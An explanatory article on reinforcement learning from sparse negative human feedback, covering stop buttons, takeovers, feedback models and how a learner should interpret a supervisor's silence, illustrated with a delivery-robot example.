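# Learning from Sparse Negative Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

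## The problem of learning only from what to avoid

Learning from sparse negative human feedback is a kind of machine learning in which a person teaches an agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, by objecting to some of what it does. This person, the *supervisor*, watches the agent and might press a stop button, reject an answer or mark a whole run as unsafe. Any such signal is an *objection*. The supervisor rarely objects and never explains what would have been right, so the agent has to work out acceptable behavior from a few objections and any other information it has.

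### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes a loop in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives some representation of its environment's current *state* and uses it to choose an *action*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π. Policies can be random, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the record of its states and actions is a *trajectory*. In the ordinary setting, the agent also receives a number after each action, the *reward*, and tries to collect as much as it can.

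A Markov decision process (MDP) joins these pieces. The survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, gives its five parts: the states, the actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The worth of a policy is the discounted reward it earns on average. If R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next and so on, and E stands for the average over many episodes run under π, then:

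$$J(\pi) = E\,[\,R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\,]$$

A related quantity, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same sum for an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and follows π from then on. It is useful because an action changes later situations and, through them, later rewards, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats as the defining feature of the formalism. For example, a turn that looks harmless can lead into a street with no safe way out.

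All of this assumes that someone has written down the reward r, which often nobody can do. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of self-driving. Travel time is easy to write as a reward, but it is hard to write a formula that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake, and people disagree about what counts as risky. It therefore helps to distinguish two rewards. The *hidden reward* assigns each state and action a number for what the supervisor really wants, and the agent never sees it. The *task reward*, if there is one, is a number the agent sees that covers only the job itself. The *cost* is the part of the hidden reward that measures harm.

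### A robot with four routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office across a campus. At the depot, it either picks one of four routes or stands still. A delivery earns 10 points, and each minute of travel subtracts 1. Some routes also carry a penalty, because the street is dangerous and the wheels leave ruts in the lawn. The last column shows the habits the robot might have picked up by imperfectly imitating human couriers.

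| Option | Minutes | Task reward | Cost | Hidden reward | Robot's initial habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 4 | 6 | 12 | −6 | 5% |
| Lawn | 5 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 15% |
| Sidewalk | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Canal path | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Standing still | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The supervisor watches through a camera and sometimes presses stop, which ends the episode. She prefers the sidewalk but never tells the robot so. The robot sees neither the cost column nor the hidden reward.

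Real robots have learned under much the same arrangement. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a person followed a small wheeled robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomy whenever it hit an obstacle, strayed into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to. The team recorded 1,926 of these disengagements over six hours and 17.4 kilometres of sidewalk, roughly one every nine metres. A neural network learned to predict which steering commands would lead to a disengagement, and the robot then steered to avoid them. On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, it averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 for a policy trained by plain imitation on the same data. The team admits that it could not replicate the rival methods perfectly, but the gap is large enough that some unfairness in the comparison would not erase it.

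### Ways of objecting

A *stop* is the barest form of negative feedback, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes it as the simplest kind of human supervision to deploy. The agent learns that its behaviour must not continue, but not what to do instead, and it may not learn which step was at fault. If the supervisor halts the robot three minutes into a lawn run, the reason might be the grass, the speed or a child up ahead. Working out which steps caused an objection is the problem of *credit assignment*. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, uses a rule of thumb that gives the largest penalty to the last step before the human intervenes and progressively smaller penalties to earlier steps, because their role in causing the intervention is less certain.

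In a *takeover* the supervisor seizes the controls, steers the robot back to safety and lets go. (*Intervention* is the usual word for a stop or a takeover.) This is the only form that includes some demonstration. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, uses the moment of the takeover to mark the state as bad and the human's actions to show a way to recover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot system called Sirius that similarly treats takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how far people trust the robot. But copying recoveries doesn't teach good driving. *RLIF*, by Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of staying out of that position.

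The supervisor can also say "no" to a single action before it happens. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari video games for four and a half hours, block each catastrophic action and substitute a safe one. Blocking identifies exactly which action the supervisor objected to, but it doesn't show how good the allowed actions were, since the supervisor blocks only what is unacceptable under any circumstances and lets merely poor play through. The method also requires an environment slow enough for a person to intervene, and it works only when a last-second change of action can still prevent the catastrophe. Many catastrophes can't be prevented that late. In Pong, a player about to lose a point may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier.

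Evaluators assign "unsafe" labels after the fact, to stretches of behaviour. Chirra and colleagues show an evaluator a whole trajectory, cut it into segments, and ask for an "unsafe" mark on any segment that contains even one unsafe state. In simple environments, a segment can be the entire episode. The label therefore also covers any harmless steps in the segment, and the learner can't tell from the label alone which state was unsafe.

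A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer has the same defect. The answer may run to several paragraphs, and the mark doesn't show whether the person objected to a false claim, a rude tone or a needless digression. A written comment would give more information. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) offers only an indirect comparison, because its marks rewarded correct answers instead of flagging bad ones. When the experimenters gave no marks, a method that depended on them could use only its first 1,000 training questions, while a method that learned from people's written comments could use another 10,000.

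### Why anyone would teach this way

Researchers use negative feedback mostly because it is easy to give. Luo and colleagues observe that for many problems it is easier to detect a mistake than to correct it optimally, and Zhang and colleagues similarly note that people who cannot perform a task at all can still recognize good work. The overseers in the Atari experiments needed only to see a catastrophe coming, not to play the games well. A yes-or-no judgment is also easier to give than a score, and Chirra and colleagues cite evidence that people give scores less consistently. In robotics the data are nearly free because companies already pay someone to walk behind the robot.

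Negative feedback does help an agent learn. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), people rated an agent as it followed their instructions in a game. A version that discarded all negative ratings learned more slowly and later received more complaints than the versions that kept them.

However, each signal carries little information, and someone must keep watching to give it. Kahn and colleagues call this constant monitoring tedious and costly. The supervisor also can't choose which acceptable behaviour she gets. That may not bother her. Spencer and colleagues assume a supervisor who wants the robot to be "good enough" that she can leave it alone, and the canal path meets that standard. But if the three-point difference between the canal path and the sidewalk matters to her, stops alone convey that poorly.

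### Three separate difficulties

The delivery robot faces at least three obstacles that people often group together as "sparse negative feedback," and they need different remedies.

The feedback is only negative. Even if a supervisor watched every run and stopped the robot every time it entered the street or the lawn, the robot would soon learn to avoid both but would still have no basis for ranking the sidewalk, the canal path and standing still, because the supervisor never objects to any of them.

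The signal is also rare, for two reasons. First, with its initial habits the robot takes the street or the lawn in about 20 runs out of 100, so most runs contain nothing to object to. Second, the supervisor may miss faults or let them go. If she stops 5 of the 20 faulty runs, the robot gets 5 objections and 95 cases of *silence* (runs to which she did not object), 15 of which were faulty. On a 3.2-kilometre test walk in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021), for example, the robot hit 2 of the 19 obstacles it met, a trash bin and a narrow pole, and its human supervisors thought neither collision serious enough to take over. Supervisors also aren't always consistent, a problem that *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from human interventions, is meant to handle.

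Sparse feedback harms learning even when it includes praise, so sparsity is a separate problem from negativity. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports that performance on an object-sorting task fell drastically when the teacher rated only some of the robot's actions. Sparse negative feedback also differs from the "sparse reward" problem elsewhere in reinforcement learning. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard hard case, points are very rare and the agent must explore until it finds some. An agent that learns from objections tries to avoid them, so it receives less feedback as it improves. After further training on one stretch of sidewalk, the LaND robot went from 101 metres between disengagements to 218 on that same stretch, which roughly halved the number of new lessons per kilometre.

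Finally, the agent or the supervisor may see only part of the situation, which is called *partial observability*. If the gardeners have reseeded half the lawn, the supervisor may stop the robot on that half and tolerate it on the other. The robot's camera shows the same green in both places, so her objections look arbitrary. The supervisor can also miss things. If the robot knocks over a bicycle along the canal, where her video feed drops out, she won't object. The usual formal treatment keeps the MDP but hides its state from the agent, so the policy must rely on the history of the agent's observations.

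A second supervisor would make feedback less rare, and a better camera would help with the limited view. Even with both, the robot would not learn that the sidewalk is better than the canal path.

### What the agent has to begin with

Whether that last gap matters depends on what the agent had before a human first objected, and methods that seem similar can differ greatly in this respect.

Some agents also have a task reward. Chirra and colleagues assume one and ask the human only about safety, and the Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues kept the game score. The delivery robot's task reward is 10 minus the minutes taken, which on its own favours the street, the option the supervisor rates worst. Once objections have ruled out the street and the lawn, the sidewalk is the best option under the same task reward. The objections therefore have to supply only a *constraint*, a limit on the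 total cost a policy may incur. A task reward also helps when feedback is rare. In the 2019 study of robot instruction, adding a reward function made learning robust at every level of feedback sparsity tested.

Others have no task reward but do have a *prior policy*, a way of behaving that predates the objections and is often learned by imitation. Pronovost and colleagues are most interested in priors that contain useful information about the task but are still far from optimal. The delivery robot has such a prior. The robot already tends to take the sidewalk, but it earns an average of 1.75 points of hidden reward per run, compared with 4 for always taking the sidewalk. Objections can steer the robot away from the street and the lawn, while the prior policy guides its choice among the remaining options.

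Some agents have only human objections to learn from. Luo and colleagues convert these into a reward of −1 for the step that led to an intervention and 0 for every other step, though they also allow a small amount of earlier data to start the learning. Any behaviour that draws no objection then receives the highest possible total reward, which is zero. Objections seem to have been enough for Kahn and colleagues' LaND robot, which drove along sidewalks without being given a description of its task, but it controlled only its heading and so could not choose to park. A delivery robot that can park has no reason to prefer making a delivery if it learns from objections alone.

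## What one objection says about the hidden reward

A stop on the lawn teaches the robot nothing unless it has some idea of when its supervisor presses the button. That idea is a *feedback model*, a formula for the probability of an objection given what the agent did and what the supervisor wants. The robot also needs a list of candidate hidden rewards, with a probability for each. Every signal then changes those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

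$$P(r \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\text{signal} \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Here r is one candidate, P(r) is its probability before the signal, and P(signal | r) comes from the feedback model. The denominator sums P(signal | r)P(r) over all candidates so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Candidates under which the signal was likely gain probability at the expense of those under which it was unlikely.

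### Counting in bits

A signal that halves the number of equally likely candidates carries one *bit* of information, and one that cuts N candidates to M carries log₂(N/M) bits. For now, we assume that the supervisor responds to every run and never makes a mistake, and we ignore the option of standing still.

Suppose she wants exactly one of the four routes and the robot has no idea which. It tries the canal path. A "no" rules out one of the four candidates, which gives the robot log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of information. A "yes" identifies the route she wants and gives log₂(4) = 2 bits. Now suppose she forbids exactly one route and accepts the other three. A "no" to the canal path identifies the forbidden route and gives 2 bits, while silence shows only that the canal path is allowed and gives 0.415 bits.

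How much a "no" tells the robot depends on how surprising it is. An error-free signal carries −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the robot gave it beforehand. The robot expected a "no" with probability 3/4 in the first four-route example and 1/4 in the second. A thief guessing a four-digit PIN learns only about 0.0001 bits from the first rejection, because almost every guess is wrong. By contrast, if a robot mostly behaves well and expects an objection on one run in a hundred, an objection can carry up to 6.6 bits. Such objections are rare, so the average is only about 0.08 bits per run, compared with 0.81 in both four-route examples.

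Mistakes reduce these figures. If the supervisor forbids one route but also stops one harmless run in ten by accident, the robot should be 77% confident after a "no" to the canal path that this is the forbidden route, and the signal provides 0.85 bits instead of 2. With errors, the usual measure takes log₂ of each candidate's new probability divided by its old one, then averages the results, weighted by the new probabilities. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot chooses its questions by this measure, averaged over the answers it might receive.

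### A stop as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general recipe for building models of human feedback. It treats any human signal as a choice among the signals the person could have given. The modeller lists those options, translates each into robot behaviour, and assumes people tend to choose the option whose behaviour they prefer.

For a stop button, the options are pressing it and doing nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the run the robot was about to complete. Pressing the button corresponds to the run so far, followed by standing still until time is up. The probability of a stop is then:

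$$P(\text{stop} \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\text{halted run})}}{e^{\beta\, r(\text{halted run})} + e^{\beta\, r(\text{full run})}}$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost never errs when β is large. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it adds the fewest assumptions about a person who accepts options that are, on average, a fixed amount worse than the best.

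Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor has to decide whether to stop a run just as the robot leaves the depot, so that a stopped run is worth 0. With β = 1, she stops 99.8% of street runs, 73% of lawn runs, 27% of canal runs and 2% of sidewalk runs. Now suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she minds ruts in the lawn, which makes a lawn run worth −1, and that she doesn't, which makes it worth 5. She would stop a lawn run 73% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second, so stopping one lawn run raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 99%. With β = 0.1, the same stop raises it only to 58%.

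The robot can't observe β directly, so it has to estimate or assume it. Ghosal and colleagues tested both approaches in simulated grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. When the simulated person was very erratic, an agent that first estimated β from practice questions learned much better rewards than one that assumed β = 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. An agent that overestimates β treats slips as deliberate, and the probability it assigns to a slip under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Underestimating β mostly leaves the agent unsure for longer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low. This seems sensible for stops too, though their evidence on stops comes only from simulation. Their user study had seven participants, who gave demonstrations and comparisons but no stops.

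The timing of a stop can also be informative. Ghosal and colleagues model the supervisor as choosing among all possible stopping times. The probability of each time is proportional to e raised to β times the reward collected by then. If she stops a lawn run at minute three, the robot can infer that the stretch after minute three was probably bad on balance and that the stretch just before it probably wasn't. This partly solves credit assignment. However, the model assumes that she can see the robot's whole planned route and chooses when to stop it accordingly. If she is slow to react, the robot will conclude that she was content with the grass it had already crossed.

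### Which signal she chose

If the supervisor has a joystick as well as a stop button, pressing stop also means choosing not to steer. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of signal *meta-choice*. In their model, the person first picks the type of signal that tends to lead to the best result, then picks a particular signal of that type.

In a test of this idea, a simulated person watched an agent cross a grid towards a goal, past a patch of lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so the person switched the agent off. An agent that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad than an agent that ignored them. In another layout, the person corrected the agent although she could have switched it off, and the agent learned from this that reaching the goal mattered. Agents that used meta-choice, the person's choice of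 which type of feedback to give, also did better on new layouts.

The benefit disappears if people don't choose this way. When the simulated person picked the type of signal at random, an agent that assumed the choice was careful formed distorted beliefs and behaved worse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption for people who choose badly among signals. This would include a supervisor who presses stop because her joystick is in her bag.

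Different objections can also imply different comparisons. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished an agent based on how well it did compared with what they expected, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour she saw. By that logic, a thumbs-down after a canal run might mean only that the supervisor expected the robot to take the sidewalk, whereas stopping the robot on the canal path would mean that she'd rather it stood still.

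### Stopping before the harm

Supervisors usually press stop because they see trouble coming. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, build a feedback model around that idea. At each step, the chance of a stop depends on the cost that the supervisor expects from there on:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\left(-\alpha\, E\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right]\right)$$

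c₀ is the cost of the agent's next action, c₁ the cost one step later, and so on. E is the average for an agent that starts in state s and keeps following policy π, or whatever policy the supervisor believes it is following. The discount γ describes how far ahead the supervisor looks, and may differ from the agent's own discount. α describes how readily she presses the button. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin call it her "worriedness" on their conference poster, *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (2023).

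If α = 1, γ = 0.8 and a robot will incur one unit of cost n steps from now and none afterwards, the expected discounted cost is 0.8ⁿ. The chance that the supervisor presses the stop button at a given step is 0.10 ten steps before the harm, 0.40 at three steps and 0.55 at one step. Because she can press it at every step, the probability that she has done so by the time the harm is one step away is 97%. A supervisor with γ = 0.97 looks further ahead and acts sooner, so the chance of a stop at ten steps is already 0.52.

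Under this model, the place where the robot stopped may be harmless, and the robot should look for the problem further along the course it was on. Res-HIL's rule of thumb instead puts the largest penalty on the last step before the intervention.

To learn from stops, the agent records each state it visits, whether the supervisor stopped it there, and the policy it was following. It describes each state by a list of features and treats cost as a weighted sum of them. It uses Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to the possible weights, and approximates these probabilities by drawing many candidate weightings. It then looks for the policy with the highest task reward minus estimated cost, tries it, collects more feedback and repeats.

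Poletti and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, using one goal and five fixed hazards. They first trained a starting agent to reach the goal quickly without regard to the hazards. A simulated supervisor then gave it ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 rounds, following the formula above with α = 1 and γ = 0.8. Afterwards, the agent collected about five times as much reward as the best of three agents trained only to reach the goal. One of those three had trained for eleven times as many epochs as the starting agent. The environment resets when the agent hits a hazard, which probably explains why avoiding hazards increased the reward so much.

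This test favours the method because the supervisor behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed, the competing agents had no feedback about hazards, and a thousand pieces of feedback is hardly sparse.

The formula also has a weakness that more data won't fix. It contains only the product of α and the cost, so a nervous supervisor watching a mild harm presses the button as often as a calm one watching a serious harm. Suppose the delivery robot believes its supervisor is ten times as nervous as she is. It will estimate the cost of the street at 1.2 instead of 12 and the cost of the lawn at 0.6 instead of 6. Subtracting these from the task reward gives 4.8 for the street, 4.4 for the lawn and 4 for the sidewalk, so the robot takes the street. The supervisor will keep stopping it about as often as it predicts, so the feedback won't correct the error.

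To test whether people behave as the formula predicts, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent in Safety Gym. In each video the agent hit at most one hazard. The volunteers said whether they would stop the agent and, if so, when. For four of the videos, the paper compares their stopping times with the formula's, with α fixed at 1 and γ at 0.98, 0.97, 0.9 or 0.7. In three of the four, the volunteers' median time was close to the formula's for at least one γ, but in the second video none of the values came close. Poletti and colleagues take this as support for the model, and the broad pattern fits. But with four values of γ to choose from for each video, a near match is fairly easy to get, and the comparison doesn't show that any single value describes people across videos.

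### Runs that end without a stop

The agent also has to interpret runs that nobody stopped. A short run without a stop isn't necessarily safe, because it may have ended before the supervisor had time to react. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) borrows a solution from the statistics of survival times. If a patient is still alive when a clinical trial ends, the researchers know only that she will outlive the trial. Statisticians call such an observation *right-censored*. Similarly, the agent can infer from a ten-step run without a stop only that the supervisor would have waited more than ten steps.

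Let hₜ be the chance that she stops the agent at step t if she hasn't done so already. The probability of a stop at exactly step τ is the chance that she let all the earlier steps pass, multiplied by h at step τ. For a run of T steps without a stop, only the waiting remains:

$$P(\text{no stop in } T \text{ steps}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

Silence is evidence about the hidden reward, and a long silence is much stronger evidence than a short one. Suppose one candidate reward implies a 5% chance of a stop at each step and another implies 20%. Ten silent steps have a probability of 0.60 under the first candidate and 0.11 under the second, which favours the first by more than five to one. A single silent step favours it by only 1.2 to 1.

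Whereas Poletti and colleagues make hₜ depend on future harm, Baur and colleagues make it depend on what the agent has already done wrong. At each step, they measure how far the agent's action falls short of the best available one. They add up these shortfalls, giving less weight to older ones, and multiply the total by a number λ that describes how unforgiving the supervisor is. If the result is x, then hₜ = 1 − e⁻ˣ.

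The feedback models now differ on the canal path. The table shows the chance of a stop when the delivery robot commits to a route. The settings are illustrative, with no time discounting.

| Route | Jeon and colleagues (β = 1) | Poletti and colleagues (α = 0.1) | Baur and colleagues (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 99.8% | 70% | 63% |
| Lawn | 73% | 45% | 39% |
| Sidewalk | 2% | 0% | 0% |
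| Canal path | 27% | 0% | 26% |

The canal path causes no harm, so a supervisor who objects only to harm never stops the robot there. But the path is three points worse than the sidewalk, so a supervisor who objects to any shortfall stops about a quarter of the canal runs. If the robot assumes it has the second kind of supervisor but actually has the first, it will misread the lack of objections. Under its assumption, ten canal runs in a row without an objection would have a probability of only 5% if the path were really three points worse. After ten such runs, the robot would therefore wrongly conclude that the canal path is nearly as good as the sidewalk.

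### How well stops work in practice

MAVRL estimates one hidden reward from several kinds of feedback at once. A neural network estimates the reward of each state or action and how uncertain that estimate is, and training adjusts the network so that its estimates make all the feedback probable. Baur and colleagues tested it with simulated stops, demonstrations, ratings and comparisons (choices between two stretches of behaviour). The table shows average scores in three small grid worlds, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores roughly 100.

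| Feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 stop records | 16.9 | 15.0 | 41.7 |
| 64 comparisons | 59.0 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 stop records | 84.1 | 90.0 | 46.1 |
| 1 demonstration | 80.4 | 95.0 | 46.5 |
| 1 demonstration and 256 stop records | 99.2 | 100.0 | 84.9 |

Stops alone can evidently teach a lot if there are enough of them. They also scored above 95 on two simple balancing and swinging tasks, where most other kinds of feedback did well too, and 69.3 on a simulated moon landing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes emergency stops as a supplement that cannot teach a reward by itself. That looks too strong as a general rule, but it is close to the truth for the grid worlds with 64 records, and a human supervisor is more likely to provide 64 than 256.

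Adding stops to a demonstration helped in all three grids, and helped most in the trap world, where neither worked well alone. The gain depended on the stops being extra signals. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of signals at 64 and divided it between demonstrations and stops, using both did no better than using demonstrations alone in any grid. On the moon landing, adding stops to demonstrations lowered the score from 115.7 to 104.5, even without that limit.

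Other feedback also protects the learner when its model of stops is wrong. In one test, the simulated supervisor was far more patient than the learner assumed. With stops alone, the score fell from 84.1 to 29.0 in the cliff world and from 90.0 to 20.0 in the sparse one. It stayed at 46.1 in the trap world, where it was already poor. With all four kinds of feedback, the learner still scored at least 90 in every grid. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real human feedback, and real supervisors could depart from the learner's model in ways that are harder to handle than uniform patience.

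### What no number of stops can reveal

Even unlimited stops from a supervisor who never errs can leave some questions about the reward unanswered. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as minutes travelled, metres of grass and metres of towpath. An error-free stop means that the rest of the robot's run would have been worth less than standing still, so it constrains only the weights of the features in that run. A stop on the lawn constrains the weights for minutes and grass, but not towpath. A comparison between a lawn run and a canal run constrains all three together. Larian and colleagues prove that, in their setting, even unlimited stops leave more rewards possible than unlimited comparisons do.

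The sidewalk and the canal path stay unranked for the delivery robot. The street and the lawn also stay unranked if the supervisor stops the robot as soon as it sets off on either one. A single answer to "sidewalk or canal path?" would be enough to rank the first pair.

A supervisor who makes mistakes could teach the robot more than one who doesn't. Under the model of Jeon and colleagues with β = 1, she stops 27% of canal runs and only 2% of sidewalk runs, so the robot could eventually rank the two routes by counting stops. But this works only if her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, in the way the formula requires. If she makes mistakes equally often on both routes, the robot can't use the counts to rank them.

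But an agent doesn't always need the full reward to behave well. Larian and colleagues also ran experiments in which a simulated teacher knew the true reward and chose which environments and signals to use. With well-chosen stops alone, the agent performed almost perfectly in new environments. In grids with lava, the teacher needed an average of 12 environments to achieve this with stops, compared with 5.5 with demonstrations.

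When the teacher instead sampled its signals at random, stops taught more than comparisons in the same grids. Touching lava carried by far the largest penalty, and the stops clustered just before the agent would have touched it. Randomly chosen pairs of runs rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about that penalty. Larian and colleagues found the reverse in a plain grid without lava, where stops left more possible rewards than any other kind of feedback when each kind had only five signals.

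## What silence says

The delivery robot's supervisor says nothing about 95 of every 100 runs, and 80 of those 95 are acceptable. That is 84%, compared with 80% of all runs, so her silence is only weak evidence that a run was acceptable. The strength of that evidence depends on how many faults she lets pass, which the robot doesn't know.

The survival model in the last section covers runs that end before the supervisor has time to react. But she may have plenty of time and still do nothing, out of habit, distraction or kindness.

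### Three ways to treat a silent run

The simplest treatment is to ignore it. Griffith and colleagues did so in 2013 in a method called policy shaping, which takes each piece of feedback as a verdict on one action. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, give the formula. If C is the chance that a verdict is right, and δ is the number of positive verdicts on an action minus the number of negative ones, then:

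$$P(\text{action is good}) = \frac{C^{\delta}}{C^{\delta} + (1-C)^{\delta}}$$

With C = 0.7, one objection lowers the probability that the lawn is a good choice from 50% to 30%, and a second lowers it to 16%. Silence leaves δ unchanged, so even after a thousand silent runs the robot has learned nothing about what she wants.

Other learners score silence as a reward of zero. They count praise as +1 and an objection as −1, then average the scores for each action. If the supervisor objects to the lawn once and then stays silent for nine more lawn runs, the lawn's average rises from −1 to −0.1. If she praises the sidewalk once and then stays silent for nine more sidewalk runs, its average drops from 1 to 0.1. She may have intended neither change. When objections are the only feedback, as in the scheme of Luo and colleagues, zero is the highest possible score, so silence counts as full approval.

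For some algorithms, scoring silence as zero has the same effect as skipping it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduces COACH, which adjusts the policy in proportion to the feedback, so zero feedback produces no adjustment.

The remaining option is to treat silence as evidence and interpret it according to the trainer. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) argue for this in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Some trainers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence means "wrong". Others object to mistakes and ignore correct actions, so their silence means "right". A learner that doesn't know which kind of trainer it has can misread the silence after most of its actions.

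### A model of the supervisor's habits

Loftin and colleagues' method, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), assumes that the trainer reacts to each action in two steps. She first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then decides whether to respond, withholding praise with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action was correct and criticism with probability μ⁻ if she thinks it was wrong.

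Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of every signal. For example, the trainer may stay silent after a correct action because she judged it correctly and withheld praise, or because she misjudged it and withheld an objection.

| Signal | Action is correct | Action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Objection | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
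| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

The two entries for silence differ by (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). If the trainer judges correctly more than half the time, silence suggests the action was right when she withholds praise more often than objections, and wrong when she does the opposite. If she withholds both equally often, silence carries no information about the action, so the learner can ignore it.

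A supervisor who has only a stop button can't give praise, so μ⁺ is 1. Since μ⁻ can't be higher than 1, under this model her silence either counts in the robot's favor or has no effect.

Loftin and colleagues assume that each situation has a single correct action, but this supervisor accepts both the sidewalk and the canal path. A robot that expected one correct route would treat her silence on the canal path as evidence against the sidewalk. The delivery robot therefore needs a modified model in which it judges each route separately, and from here on "correct" means acceptable.

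### How much one silence is worth

Let ε = 0.1 and μ⁺ = 1. When the supervisor objects to a route, the robot should compare how likely that objection was if the route is faulty with how likely it was if the route is acceptable:

$$\frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{acceptable})} = \frac{0.9\,(1-\mu^-)}{0.1\,(1-\mu^-)} = 9$$

The rate at which she withholds objections cancels out, so one objection multiplies the odds of a fault by nine whether she reports nearly every fault or hardly any. If the robot's estimate of the probability of a fault was 50% before the objection, it should be 90% afterward.

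The withholding rate doesn't cancel for silence:

$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{acceptable})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{faulty})} = \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,\mu^-}{0.1 + 0.9\,\mu^-}$$

Dividing the logarithm of 9 by the logarithm of this ratio gives the number of silences that cancel one objection.

| Share of perceived faults she reports | Silent if acceptable | Silent if faulty | Shift in odds per silence | Silences that cancel one objection |
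|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.73 | 4 |
| 25% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 1.26 | 10 |
| 5% | 99.5% | 95.5% | 1.04 | 54 |

When a supervisor reports only some of the faults she perceives, her silence is weaker evidence that the robot did well, but an objection is still as strong a sign of a fault. A robot that treats silence as if she reported every fault she perceives would disregard an objection after one run without a complaint. If she reports only 5% of them, it should wait for 54 such runs.

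The figure of 54 silences per objection fits how often she would object, though it looks extreme. She would stop a faulty route about once in 22 runs and an acceptable one about once in 200, and 54 is between 22 and 200.

The result depends on the source of the supervisor's mistakes. In SABL, she makes mistakes when judging the run, and if she seldom reports anything, she seldom reports her misjudgements either. Accidental presses of the stop button don't become rarer when she reports fewer faults, so a quiet supervisor's objections are reliable only if such accidents are rare. If she accidentally stops 1% of acceptable runs, an objection favours a fault by 50 to 1 when she stops half of all faulty runs, but by only 5 to 1 when she stops 5% of them.

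SABL also assumes that the trainer withholds feedback at the same rate for every fault. If she always stops the robot in the street but never bothers to correct it on the lawn, each silence on the lawn makes the robot more confident that grass is acceptable.

### Working out the habits

Usually μ⁺ and μ⁻ are unknown. Loftin and colleagues offer a second algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), that estimates the trainer's habits and the correct actions together. In situations where explicit feedback has already established what is right, the algorithm can count how often right and wrong actions drew a response. It can then apply that pattern to situations with little feedback.

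I-SABL starts from a random guess at the correct actions. It works out how probable the whole history would be under every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1, given that guess. It then revises the guess by choosing, in each situation, the action with the highest score:

$$\alpha\,(n^+ - n^-) + \beta\, n^0$$

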